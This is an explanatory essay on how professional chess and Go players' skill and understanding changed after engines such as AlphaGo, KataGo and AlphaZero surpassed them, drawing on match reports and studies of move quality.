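# How expert communities changed after machines surpassed them: evidence from chess, Go and other fields

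## What it means for a machine to surpass a community of experts

Computer programs now play chess and Go better than any person. In chess the change began in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue won a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In Go it came in 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol and then Ke Jie, two of the strongest players alive. Professionals in both games still study, teach and compete for prize money, although they have software that would beat any of them. Because every move is recorded in both games, researchers can compare how experts played before and after machines overtook them. In *When machines take over*, the sociologist Fabian Anicker (2025) argues that professional chess can serve as a model case for what superhuman AI does to a field, and suggests that something similar may follow in medicine and law.

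### How the games work

Each chess player starts with sixteen pieces on a board of 64 squares and wins by checkmate, which means attacking the enemy king so that it cannot escape. Many games between strong players end in a draw. Players have long measured the value of pieces in pawns (a knight or a bishop is worth about three, a rook five, a queen nine). Chess engines, which are programs that evaluate positions and recommend moves, use the same unit. An evaluation of +0.80 means that White's position is about as good as being 0.8 pawns ahead. A centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn, and a move's centipawn loss is how much worse it is than the move the engine recommends. If the best move would have kept White at +0.80 and White's actual move leaves +0.30, the loss is 50 centipawns.

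That figure is based on strong replies, which human opponents do not always find. *How computers changed the world of chess* (Luci Kelemen, 2025) describes a last-round game at Norway Chess 2025 in which Fabiano Caruana pushed a pawn and the engine immediately marked the move as a blunder. Caruana thought it very likely threw away the win. But his opponent, the world champion Gukesh Dommaraju, had about five seconds left, and Caruana won.

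Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move, but a player who completely surrounds an enemy group removes it from the board. The aim is to enclose more territory than the opponent, measured in points. Black has the advantage of going first, so White receives compensation points, called komi. The American Go teacher Nate Morse, in an interview with the game designer Frank Lantz, puts fair komi at about 7.5 points; the half point prevents draws. A standard pattern, or joseki, is an established sequence of moves in one corner that players consider fair to both sides.

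When the players are unequal, the weaker one takes Black and places handicap stones on the board before White's first move. Two handicap stones give Black only one additional move, because Black would have gone first anyway, but Black also avoids nearly all of the komi. Morse values the additional move and the reduction in komi together at 18 to 18.5 points.

Go engines usually report a win rate, the estimated probability that a given side will win from the current position. A self-taught engine bases this estimate on games against itself, so it applies to a game between two players of roughly the engine's strength. The move with the highest win rate doesn't always give the largest lead in points. AlphaGo chose moves by win rate alone, and when it was ahead it would give up points for safety, which looked like slack play to people watching. KataGo, an open-source engine created by the American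 researcher David Wu, also estimates the score in points. Morse thinks this is a large part of why players adopted it, since people judge a game by counting points and could now check their count.

### What counts as surpassing

"Surpass" here refers only to strength. Machines have surpassed the experts at a task once the best machine reliably outperforms the best person under ordinary conditions. In a board game, that means the normal rules, a normal time limit and no head start for either side.

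Winning a single match does not mean that a machine has surpassed a community of experts. Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996, and Deep Blue clinched the 1997 rematch only in the sixth and final game. These opposite results show that the two players were close, but not which would have won over ten more matches.

A machine can surpass experts and still make mistakes. In chess, computers have worked out perfect play only for the end of the game, using complete tables that were nearly finished by 2012 for positions with seven or fewer pieces. Nobody has completed the tables for eight pieces, and a game starts with 32. Kelemen's article reports these limits, so its description of chess as a game that machines have "already solved" is too strong. In Go, Morse says that KataGo still makes mistakes, even against a copy of itself. He believes a perfect player would beat it by less than one full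 stone, about 14 points, and suspects the margin is nearer to the komi, the points White receives for moving second. This is one strong amateur's judgement, and there is no perfect player to test it against. Morse adds that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, has sometimes said in his commentaries that he thinks a KataGo recommendation is wrong.

KataGo is a harder case for the definition. The researcher Tony Wang and others trained a program specifically to beat it, and the program found that KataGo misjudged whether certain groups of stones nested inside one another would live or die. People could learn to exploit this error by hand and win under the normal rules, so until the weakness was fixed, KataGo was not reliably better than opponents who knew the trick. Its developers then trained it on such positions, and Morse reports that the trick no longer works, though he expects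 that other, less obvious weaknesses remain. It seems right to say that KataGo had surpassed the professionals throughout, since learning the trick did not enable anyone to play the rest of the game at its level. But that conclusion depends partly on what "reliably" means, and it might not hold in a field where an adversary can choose the conditions.

Surpassing people at a task is different from replacing them. A machine replaces people when others stop asking them to do the task, and whether that happens depends on what those others wanted from it. Chess engines have been stronger than every grandmaster for about two decades, yet according to Kelemen the game is more popular than ever.

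### When it happened

By this definition, chess engines surpassed the best players some years after the first lost match in 1997. Kelemen writes that top grandmasters could still compete for roughly a decade after Deep Blue. They steered the game away from tactical complications, where the machines already outcalculated them, and towards slow positions with long-term advantages that the machines tended to miss. The methods they needed grew more and more extreme and then stopped working. Kelemen names Ruslan Ponomariov's win over the program Fritz, at a team event in 2005, as the last human victory under regular competitive conditions. About 2005 is a reasonable estimate, but the exact date is uncertain because Kelemen's account is a popular history and a "last win" also depends on whether anyone keeps arranging such games. Since then grandmasters have needed a head start in material to compete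 at all, and Anicker judges that no elite player could now hope to win even one game against the best engine.

The transition was much faster in Go. According to Fortune (2016), experts had expected a program to need at least another decade to beat a professional, until AlphaGo defeated a European champion in 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, a far stronger player, in four games out of five. Lee's win came after three straight losses, and DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, told reporters that AlphaGo's loss would help his team find the program's weaknesses. In May 2017 AlphaGo won all three games against Ke Jie. Morse recalls that many people had still given Ke a chance, and he thinks they were wrong. If Lee's win leaves some doubt about 2016, little remains after the match with Ke, so the transition took fourteen months in Go, compared with about eight years in chess.

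In 2016, professional Go players could study AlphaGo's published games but could not use it to analyze their own, because DeepMind had not released the program. Leela, a Go engine that players could run on their own computers, became publicly available in February 2017. Daily practice with an engine could therefore explain only changes in human play after that release. A change that began in the spring of 2016 would have to come from watching AlphaGo or from the shock of its victory.

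### Hand-coded and self-taught engines

Grandmasters resisted for years partly because of how programmers built the engines. No computer can follow a chess game to its end from an early position, so an engine has to stop calculating somewhere and evaluate the position it has reached. Deep Blue and its successors did this with an evaluation function that people wrote by hand. According to Anicker, chess masters explained what a piece is worth or which arrangements of pawns are weak, and programmers turned the explanations into rules. Anicker writes that the machine applied these rules to more than ten million positions for a move, while a grandmaster might calculate about 100.

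The method was weak because masters know more than they can put into words. An experienced player sees that a position looks bad because it resembles others that went badly, but often cannot say why. None of this knowledge reached the program, so the engines of the 1990s were excellent in chaotic positions and poor in quiet ones that called for a plan. Kasparov suspected that a human player had secretly helped Deep Blue in 1997. He never proved it, but Anicker points out that the charge was at least plausible, because human intuition would have improved the machine. By 2017, human intervention could only make an engine play worse.

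AlphaGo worked differently. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) recounts that it first learned which moves were plausible from the games of human experts, then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, keeping what won. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, skipped the human games and started from random play. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in late 2017, extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Given only the rules, it mastered chess within hours and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional engines of the time. In 2019 Leela Chess Zero (not the Leela that Go players used in 2017), an engine built on the same principle, overtook the best hand-coded program while calculating about a thousandth as many moves. Stockfish's developers then added a neural network of their own.

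AlphaZero changed the source of chess machines' knowledge, a dozen years after machines had surpassed people at the game. A player who studied with a hand-coded engine got human ideas about chess, checked by far deeper calculation. A self-taught engine could use ideas that no person had had. According to Anicker, Leela Chess Zero rediscovered many familiar principles and also played strategies that were unknown in professional chess. So when people's play changes, it matters a good deal which kind of engine they were using.

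The two kinds overlap more than their names suggest. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee began its training on human games, and KataGo's developers still welcome volunteers' reports of positions it misjudges, which they can use to train it.

### Measuring the gap: Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Handicap games can measure how far ahead the machines are. The organisers give the person a head start and see how large it must be before the results are roughly equal. Games without a handicap can no longer measure the gap, because the person loses nearly all of them.

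A match in Seoul in July 2026, marking ten years since Lee's games with AlphaGo, was the first serious attempt at this with the best human player. *“2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결* (이, 2026) set out the terms beforehand. Shin Jin-seo would play three games with a two-stone handicap against KataGo, the engine that Korean professionals most often train with. He would receive 50 million won per game and another 50 million for each win, plus a luxury car if he won at least twice. Shin chose the handicap himself. He thought beating the engine in an even game was now impossible, three stones would favour him, and two were worth a try.

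The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours for each game and then a single 30-second overtime period. KataGo had no overall limit but had to make each move within 20 seconds. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), the organisers also stopped it from computing while Shin was thinking. The second game lasted 290 moves (천, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, 2026), so KataGo had at most about 48 minutes for its half of them.

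Shin resigned the first game, according to 이데일리's *두 점 먼저 놓고도 못 넘은 AI의 벽…신진서, 카타고에 불계패* (2026). By Morse's account, a strange third move from KataGo unsettled him, and he played too cautiously, then overcorrected and started a fight in the centre that he could not win. In the second game he chose the flying knife, one of the longest and most complicated standard patterns, which fills a whole corner and leaves less room for later trouble. KataGo has no stored list of such patterns, but Shin had memorised this one using KataGo's analysis. He played it without error and won by 4.5 points. The third game had no major fight in the middle, and he won it by 11.5 points.

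The simplest way to measure the gap from these scores is to subtract the final margin from the starting lead. That lead was 18.5 points in the third game, according to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026).

| Game | Result for Shin | Points lost from an 18.5-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Lost by resignation | No final score |
| 19 July | Won by 4.5 | 14 |
| 21 July | Won by 11.5 | 7 |

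羊城晚报 puts the two stones at about 17 points, which would lower both figures by 1.5. Either way, Shin finished each game with less than his starting advantage. In an even game with fair komi, neither side starts ahead, so the same play would have lost by about 14 points in one game and about 7 in the third. Morse noticed that 7 points is roughly the size of the komi, so the third game might have been close without handicap stones or komi, though he said he did not really believe it.

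He was right to doubt it, because the subtraction assumes that both sides would have played the same way from an even start, and Shin would not have. A player with a large lead can safely give up a few points to simplify the position. Morse thinks most of the points Shin lost in the third game were deliberate trades of this kind, which would make the gap look wider than it is. But the lead also let Shin avoid fighting. From an even start, a player who avoids every fight against KataGo still loses gradually, and fighting has usually led to a quicker loss.

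KataGo was probably below full strength. Its handicap mode makes it play more aggressively when it gives a weaker opponent a head start. The developers trained this mode by matching copies of KataGo that could search more against copies that could search less. Morse believes the organisers had turned the mode down, but KataGo's odd third move in the first game looked to him just like handicap play, and he had no good explanation for it. He says the sponsors want to hold a match every year and gradually strengthen the settings.

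Three games is also a very small sample. The Chinese engine FineArt regularly gives professionals a two-stone handicap in casual online games at a minute a move, and Morse estimates that it wins about 90% of these games, perhaps slightly fewer against the very best players. A player with a 10% chance in each game would win at least two out of three only about 3% of the time, so Shin, with five hours on his clock and a restrained opponent, very likely had a better chance than that. How much better is hard to say, since a player with a 25% chance would do so about 16% of the time.

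An engine's win rate is a forecast for a player who will play like an engine for the rest of the game, so it can overstate a human's chances. At the start of the third game, the engine's estimate gave Shin a 99% chance of winning, according to 信報. Professionals with the same head start lose to FineArt about nine times in ten.

The match supports a rough estimate of the gap between the best human player and the engine. With a two-stone handicap, a long clock and restrictions on the engine, he can win, but he can also lose badly with the same two stones. The match gives no reason to think he would win an even game, and Shin had said as much before it started.

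Shin won the series against AI 2–1 with a head start of about 18 points in every game, but many readers will have seen the result without the handicap. The headline of 권 (2026), *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, is about a move by Shin that surpassed AI, and PC Gamer's headline is *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. 천 was more careful and called Shin the first player to win an official game against KataGo, "though with two stones".

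## Whether people became more skilled

Skill here means how good a player's moves are in positions where the player had to choose. Game results cannot show whether players as a group became more skilled over time, because one player's win is another's loss. If all professionals improved by the same amount, they would still beat one another about as often as before.

Ratings have the same defect. Chess players gain rating points when they score better than expected against an opponent and lose points when they score worse. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, the Elo system sets the expected score of a player rated R₁ against a player rated R₂ at

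1 / (1 + 10^(−(R₁ − R₂)/400))

The Elo formula predicts a player's score from only the difference between the two players' ratings. A player rated 2400 should score about 0.76 per game against one rated 2200, and so should an 1800 player against a 1600 player. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, point out that an improvement shared equally by everyone leaves these differences unchanged. A whole community could therefore get better at chess without its ratings changing, so detecting the improvement requires an external standard.

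### Why the judge has to be stronger than the players

Engines supply that standard, since they can score any recorded move by how much worse it is than the engine's own choice. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) argue in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* that this works only if the engine is clearly better than the people. An engine of human strength would be no more reliable than the people it scored, and its scores could not show improvement beyond its own level.

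Chess analysts have met this problem in practice. *AI-powered mechanisms as judges* (2022) covers 286 games from tied world championship matches, scored with the engine Stockfish 16. In one game between Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov, Karpov's total loss was below zero, as if he had played better than the engine. This can happen when a player finds a move that the engine had underrated, because the engine then evaluates the position more favourably after the move than before it. Such games are rare among people, but engines routinely have negative losses. *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge* (Ismail, 2023) reports negative average losses for the top chess engines, which were stronger than the engines used to score them.

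Researchers had no program suitable for judging professional Go play until 2017. Once they had one, they could also run it on old games and score the players of 1950 and 2021 by the same standard.

### Skill or likeness to the engine

A good score might mean that a player decides well, or only that the player's choices resemble the engine's. If two moves lead to the same win rate, a player gets full marks for either, so the score doesn't just count matching moves. But the engine estimates those win rates, and professionals now train with the same engines that researchers use to score them. In *Exact, Exacting*, a 2021 article for the chess site Lichess, cynosureChess warned that players who prepare with one version of Stockfish will look more accurate when that version does the scoring. With a different version, another championship might have been rated the most accurate.

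Some evidence suggests that the scores measure more than how closely a player's moves resemble the engine's. Shin, Kim and Kim compared nearly a million moves by the winners and losers of games between Korean professionals. Winners gave up an average of 3.43 percentage points of win rate per move, and losers gave up 3.88. The difference is small, but it is in the direction we would expect if the scores reflect something that helps people win games against each other.

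They also looked at a 13-year-old professional who confessed to using an engine in an online match in 2020. She gave up 1.02 points per move over the first 50 moves of that match, compared with 2.35 in her 51 other matches. They rightly take this as support for the measure, but the score alone cannot distinguish a player who has learned to find good moves from one who is copying them. Professionals are not allowed to consult engines during official games, so the remaining concern there is that they copy moves from memory.

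Accuracy is also only part of skill. Ismail measured mistakes in expected points, with a win worth one point, and combined them with results into an overall score. In elite games, mistakes lost Bobby Fischer 0.75 points per game, Kasparov 0.71 and Magnus Carlsen 0.66. All three had the same overall score, which suggests that Fischer's opponents made more mistakes against him. Some players are good at setting problems that people fail to solve, and engine scores don't measure that skill, as with Caruana's "blunder" at Norway Chess.

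### Professional Go since 1950

The longest record comes from Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*. They scored more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using KataGo as the judge. For each move KataGo simulated 10,000 game patterns, 58 billion in all. The researchers then calculated a Decision Quality Index, or DQI:

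DQI = 100 − (win rate after the engine's best move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move would have left a player with a 54% win rate and the player's own move left 51%, the DQI is 97. A player who always chose KataGo's move would score 100.

The researchers took each player's median score for each year and estimated how that year differed from 1950, holding the player constant. The trend therefore compares the same people at different times and doesn't simply reflect stronger players replacing weaker ones. Scores were nearly flat for 66 years, which surprised the researchers, who had expected steady progress, and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. In a separate regression, ordinary moves scored about 0.6 percentage points higher after superhuman engines arrived, and moves that first made a game differ from all earlier recorded games improved by more.

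A gain of 0.6 percentage points per move adds up to about 18 percentage points of win rate over a game's first 60 moves, since each player makes 30 of them. This simple sum assumes that the opponent has not improved. Opponents had improved too, so an outside judge of the moves was needed to detect the gain.

The flat line shows that two generations of full-time study brought openings hardly any closer to the standard of a modern engine. But the researchers scored only the first 60 moves of each game, and professional games in the Korean data average 216. Go professionals could have become much better at middle-game fighting or the endgame between 1950 and 2016 without changing the DQI.

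### Did the players just memorise the moves?

Professionals could have raised their scores by memorising engine moves, without getting better at choosing moves themselves. Shin and colleagues tested this hypothesis in several ways.

The researchers first excluded every move that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of moves. (Some retellings mistakenly give this figure as a share of the improvement.) Scores for the remaining 60% rose after 2016 in much the same way, so players were choosing better moves even when they departed from the engine's first choice. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that players only memorised that first choice. It is weaker evidence against the version in which they memorised other engine moves, since players studied with several engines and an engine typically displays several candidate moves. A player who had memorised Leela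 Zero's first choice, or KataGo's second, would still be counted as differing from the engine.

Later moves are a harder test of skill because, by move 21, 99% of games had left every sequence in the record and reached a whole-board position that no professional had faced before. The researchers divided moves 1 to 60 into blocks of ten and looked for gains in the later blocks, where memorising the best move for each position would be practically impossible. They report improvement for moves 21 to 50 as well as for the first 20, but not for moves 51 to 60. Memory for local patterns could explain part of the gain after move 20, because a new whole-board position can contain familiar corners, and some standard patterns, such as Shin Jin-seo's flying knife, run for many moves. However, a player still has to judge which pattern suits the rest of the board.

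The researchers also examined replies to an opponent who left the engine's sequence, such as the fourth move of a game in which the first two moves matched KataGo's choices and the third did not. These replies also improved after 2016, which would not be expected if players had only memorised the engine's sequence. Preparation could again explain some of the improvement, however, because players with an engine at home can try out likely deviations and see the best answer to each.

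Together, the tests make it very unlikely that players only recited long sequences, but they don't rule out that players had memorised many fragments. Go experts relied on remembered patterns long before engines existed, so knowing better fragments may still count as skill.

### Where the gains were, and who made them

A second group of researchers found a similar rise using a different engine, Leela Zero, an open-source program from late 2017. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) used it to score the first thirty moves of 24,973 games played by 1,241 professionals from 2015 to 2019, a total of 749,190 moves. Before February 2017, when the first superhuman engine reached the public, players lost an average of 2.47 percentage points of win rate per move. Afterwards they lost 0.756 points less, or about 30%. In a version of the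 model that allowed for trends, the gain grew from about 0.2 points in the first quarter after the release to as much as 1.3.

Players also made fewer serious mistakes. The researchers counted a move as an error if it left the player's win rate at least 10 percentage points lower than after their previous move. The number of errors fell by 33.7%, from roughly one in six games to one in nine. The largest drop in win rate in a game shrank by 21.9%.

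Most of the gains came in the opening. Choi and colleagues found that players under 27 improved more than older ones, with an additional gain of 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves but only 0.050 over the first 180. That leaves about 0.02 points per move for moves 31 to 180. Shin, Kim and Kim scored 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals and found improvement up to about move 50 but none between moves 51 and 140, where players lose most to the engine.

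Choi and colleagues suggest that players had the most to learn in the opening because so many moves are possible there and calculation helps so little. A simpler reason is that openings resemble one another, so players can use what they learn from one game in the next.

Players may also have improved in the middle game without their scores showing it, because the positions became harder. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured tension, their term for how strongly the fates of different groups and contested areas depend on one another. They had KataGo predict who would end up owning each point, placed extra stones at random, and recorded which areas changed together. Professionals after 2016 kept more of the board unsettled than their predecessors did. A player who gives up the same win rate per move in more complex positions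 has arguably become more skilled. Nobody has adjusted the middle-game scores for this complexity, so the improvement remains a guess.

Weaker professionals gained most. The bottom tenths of the field improved by up to 49.3% and the top tenth by up to 44.8%. These percentages are close, and some of the narrowing between strong and weak players is arithmetic. If everyone's losses per move fall by nearly half, players who were losing more gain more in absolute terms. By engine scores, younger players improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones. Their win rate against older opponents also rose, from 53.1% in 2015 and 2016 to 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. After adjustment for rank and other differences, the gain was 2.4 percentage points, and better opening moves accounted for about a fifth of it.

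### Did the weakest overtake the old champions?

A misread chart is the basis for a much stronger popular claim, that within a few years of AlphaGo the weakest professionals were better than the strongest had been before. The line on the chart shows the average quality of all players' moves, and the narrow band around it shows the researchers' uncertainty about that average. Readers took the band for the range from the worst player to the best, so when the whole band rose, they concluded that even the worst players had surpassed the earlier best.

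In Choi and colleagues' data, the standard deviation across 1,241 players was 0.67 points, so most players fell within about 1.3 points of the average. The average itself is known to within about 0.04 points. A rise of 0.756 points is very large compared with the uncertainty in the average, but moderate compared with the spread among players. A weak professional who began 1.3 points below the average and gained 0.756 would still be more than half a point below the *old* average, and much further below the old champions. This calculation is rough, because the spread mixes games from before and after the change and some players had few games, but no plausible correction would make the claim true.

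### Accuracy in world championship chess

Chess has a longer record of measured accuracy, which followed a different pattern. In *Chess Fans Booed This Year's World Championship, but Computers Cheered*, Carron (2018) used Stockfish to evaluate more than 82,000 moves from 132 years of title games. Average centipawn loss fell over the whole period, and faster in the last decade. It was below 10 for the 2018 match between Carlsen and Caruana. The Lichess analysis found some Victorian games in which the two players' averages totaled more than 200, then a marked improvement under Emanuel Lasker and José Raúl Capablanca in the early twentieth century, and another from about 2007.

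A well-known weakness of centipawn loss is that it ignores how much an error affects the likely result. A player who slips from nine pawns ahead to seven has lost 200 centipawns but is still winning easily, while the same drop from an equal position may lose the game. Ismail's measure in expected points avoids this problem. The table gives his averages for the champions with the three highest and three lowest overall scores.

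| Player | World champion | Title games scored | Points given away per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilhelm Steinitz | 1886–1894 | 115 | 1.30 |
| Max Euwe | 1935–1937 | 63 | 1.13 |
| Mikhail Tal | 1960–1961 | 42 | 1.11 |
| Garry Kasparov | 1985–2000 | 197 | 0.52 |
| Viswanathan Anand | 2007–2013 | 88 | 0.40 |
| Magnus Carlsen | 2013–2023 | 56 | 0.41 |

Progress was uneven. According to Chessdom's *Gukesh vs Ding Liren is the most precise World Championship*, Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, remained the most accurate until Karpov half a century later. The article also ranks the 2024 match as the most accurate of all, but Ismail calculated this before the match ended.

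Most of the fall from Steinitz's figure to Anand's had happened by Kasparov's title matches, which ended in 2000, before machines had clearly surpassed people. Engines were useful for preparation in the 1990s, so they may explain part of Kasparov's figure, but not the fall in the century before him. Chess players were improving without superhuman help, which the DQI does not show for Go openings.

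Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi set the record for accuracy in a single game in the third game of their 2021 match, which was a draw. Carlsen lost an average of 2 centipawns per move and Nepomniachtchi lost 3.

Such figures exaggerate how well people now choose moves at the board. cynosureChess noticed that the most accurate games tended to be short. The players followed openings that others had already analysed in depth, exchanged pieces early, and reached endings in which every sensible move kept the draw. Players lose few centipawns in such positions. Home preparation also lowers the figure. If a player makes 20 moves from memory with no loss, then works out 20 more during the game with an average loss of 10, the average for the game is 5. Some researchers leave out the first 15 moves for this reason, but the championship averages include them.

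Errors in old records can also make past play look worse than it was. In Carron's most striking example, a game from 1957, Mikhail Botvinnik apparently lost an advantage of 690 centipawns. A reader commenting on Lichess' *Exact, Exacting* pointed out that the circulating record of that game is wrong and that Botvinnik played a different 32nd move, which was probably the best one.

Draw rates can show whether chess players improved without relying on an engine to judge their moves. Stronger players draw more often with one another, so if everyone improves, draws should become more common even if ratings don't change. Ben-Moshe and Genesove found this pattern in 3.9 million tournament games. The draw rate rose from about 24% between 2015 and early 2020 to about 28% between late 2021 and late 2023, while the median rating fell from 1951 to 1928. Draws also rose by about four percentage points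 when the same two people played each other in both periods with the same colours. By this measure, a player rated 2000 in the later period performed like one rated 2144 in the earlier period, and a 1700 player like one rated 1906.

Ben-Moshe and Genesove connect the rise with the September 2020 release of Stockfish 12, a much improved version and the first to use a neural network. But the release fell in the middle of the pandemic. For eighteen months most players had few tournaments and plenty of time to study or play online, and those who improved came back with their old ratings. That would also make players seem stronger than their ratings, especially at the lower levels, where there is most room to improve. The higher draw rate lasted until the end of the data, by which time many of those ratings should have caught up, which counts somewhat against the pandemic explanation. The researchers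 had no information on moves, preparation or engine use, so they could not separate the two explanations.

### What else could explain the improvement?

All the evidence so far compares players before and after some date, and other things changed over the same period. The ideal comparison group would be professionals who never had access to engines, but Choi and colleagues say no such group exists.

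In Go, some rival explanations fit the timing badly. Game databases and online play spread over many years, during which the DQI hardly moved, so it is hard to see why they would suddenly take effect in 2017. The pandemic came too late, because the games Choi and colleagues studied end in 2019. Younger entrants may have raised the general standard, but that cannot explain why the same individuals improved. They could have contributed indirectly by forcing older players to work harder.

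The effect of engines on skill is harder to isolate in chess, because databases, online play and stronger engines arrived over the same decades and players used them together. The closest thing to an experiment is a study by Gaessler and Piezunka, summarised by Choi and colleagues, of chess computers that were still weaker than the best people. It used the fact that Western European players could get these computers from 1977, but Soviet players only from 1989. Access helped, mainly for weaker players who had few good training partners.

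A before-and-after comparison can easily credit a machine with a change it did not cause. Cerioli and colleagues followed tension in professional Go from 1980 to 2026 and found that it began to climb around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo. They note that the rise coincided with early programs such as Crazy Stone, but those programs played at amateur level, and professionals probably did not change their style to follow them. Something else was probably happening in professional Go by then. It need not have been an improvement, since tension falls as skill rises among ordinary players, but it could have continued into the years when stronger engines arrived.

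Choi and colleagues made several comparisons that partly test whether engines caused the improvement. They found no improvement in move quality after a release of Crazy Stone in 2015, which suggests that more practice against a weak program was not enough. Players in China and South Korea improved more than players in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was much lower. Younger players, who were probably quicker to take up engines, pulled ahead of older ones only after February 2017. Each comparison has an obvious weakness. Japan differs from its neighbours in many ways besides engine use, and players in their teens and early twenties might have been about to improve anyway. Still, all of these differences are what one would expect if engines were the cause.

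South Korean professionals doing compulsory military service are closer to a control group. Shin, Kim and Kim identified those who were serving when engines became available. These men could enter at most one tournament a month and had neither the time nor the computers to study with an engine. Their moves showed no significant improvement. After open-source engines appeared in October 2017, the other players narrowed their gap to the engine by 0.278 percentage points per move relative to the soldiers. Between AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 and that release, when players could watch AlphaGo's games but not use it to analyse positions, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

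To check whether army life itself holds players back, the researchers looked at men who served in 2015, before the engines were available, and found no significant effect on their moves. The sample was small, so the check could have missed a modest effect. Soldiers in 2018 were also cut off from colleagues who were learning from the engines, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the engines and how much from other players.

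## Whether people understood what they learned

Professionals chose better moves after they began to study with engines, but a good move gets the same score whether the player understands why that kind of move works, remembers the answer to that position, or has an engine showing the move on a screen.

A queen sacrifice that AlphaZero found in chess can help show whether a player understands an idea or has only memorized it. White moves a bishop to g5, Black drives it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. White could have moved the bishop there directly, so the detour changes only the position of Black's pawn. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White then stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn is still on h7.

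One test for memory is to change a detail that matters in a position and see whether the player's answer changes too. A player who merely remembers a sacrifice is likely to play it in both versions. Understanding should also carry over to positions that look different but depend on the same idea, so testing it requires new examples. A test for dependence on the engine compares a player's unaided moves with the same player's unaided moves from before the engine arrived. Comparing play with and without the engine is not enough, because almost everyone plays worse without one.

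How well someone performs with a tool can be a poor guide to what they can do alone. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, compared the same players in conventional chess, engine tournaments and "centaur" tournaments, where a person and a program play as a team. They found that adopting AI made the players' traditional competitive abilities obsolete.

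The gains in professional Go may have come partly from memorization. They did not come from consulting engines during play, which is banned in official games.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The bishop detour comes from the most direct test of understanding so far. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for ideas that people did not use, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

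AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into long lists of numbers, one list per layer. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a weighted sum of the numbers in a layer, which is higher when the concept is present. To find the weights, they used AlphaZero's search, which produces a preferred line of play and many rejected ones. They looked for the simplest set of weights, v, that gave the preferred line at least as high a score as the rejected line at every step t:

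minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's numbers for the preferred and rejected lines, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Keeping that sum small pushes most weights to zero. When the purpose of a plan was to avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality. To favour ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training, they started from positions where two versions of it, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.

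Many of the resulting concepts were familiar or applied to only one position. The researchers first tested whether another machine could learn them. For each concept, the student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than a fifth of the example positions. The researchers trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others. Students improved much more after training on a concept's examples than after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

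They then checked whether the concepts were new. In one late layer of AlphaZero's network, positions from its own games varied along 8,269 independent directions, and positions from grandmasters' games along 7,857. A concept passed if the directions from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than those from grandmasters' games. This test removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. It measures novelty mathematically, within AlphaZero's network, and doesn't prove that no player had ever thought of a concept that passed.

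All four grandmasters held or had held world championship titles. Each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
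|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The share of puzzles the grandmasters solved rose from 25% to 47%. The final puzzles were new, so the grandmasters could not have solved them by remembering earlier answers. This improvement is therefore better evidence of understanding than a rise in accuracy over whole games.

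The sample is very small, however. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, so if each concept counts as one observation, eight improvements, three ties and two declines with a net gain of 11 puzzles give a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, not the seven implied by the reported figures. The researchers call the result a proof of concept.

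A bigger problem is that the human part of the study had no control group, whereas the student networks were compared with others trained on random positions. After seeing a dozen AlphaZero solutions, a grandmaster might have improved just by learning to distrust the natural move and look for a stranger one. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but argue, perhaps rightly, that players at this level already search for non-obvious ideas. Giving the grandmasters new puzzles from concepts they had not studied would have shown how much of the gain was specific to the teaching.

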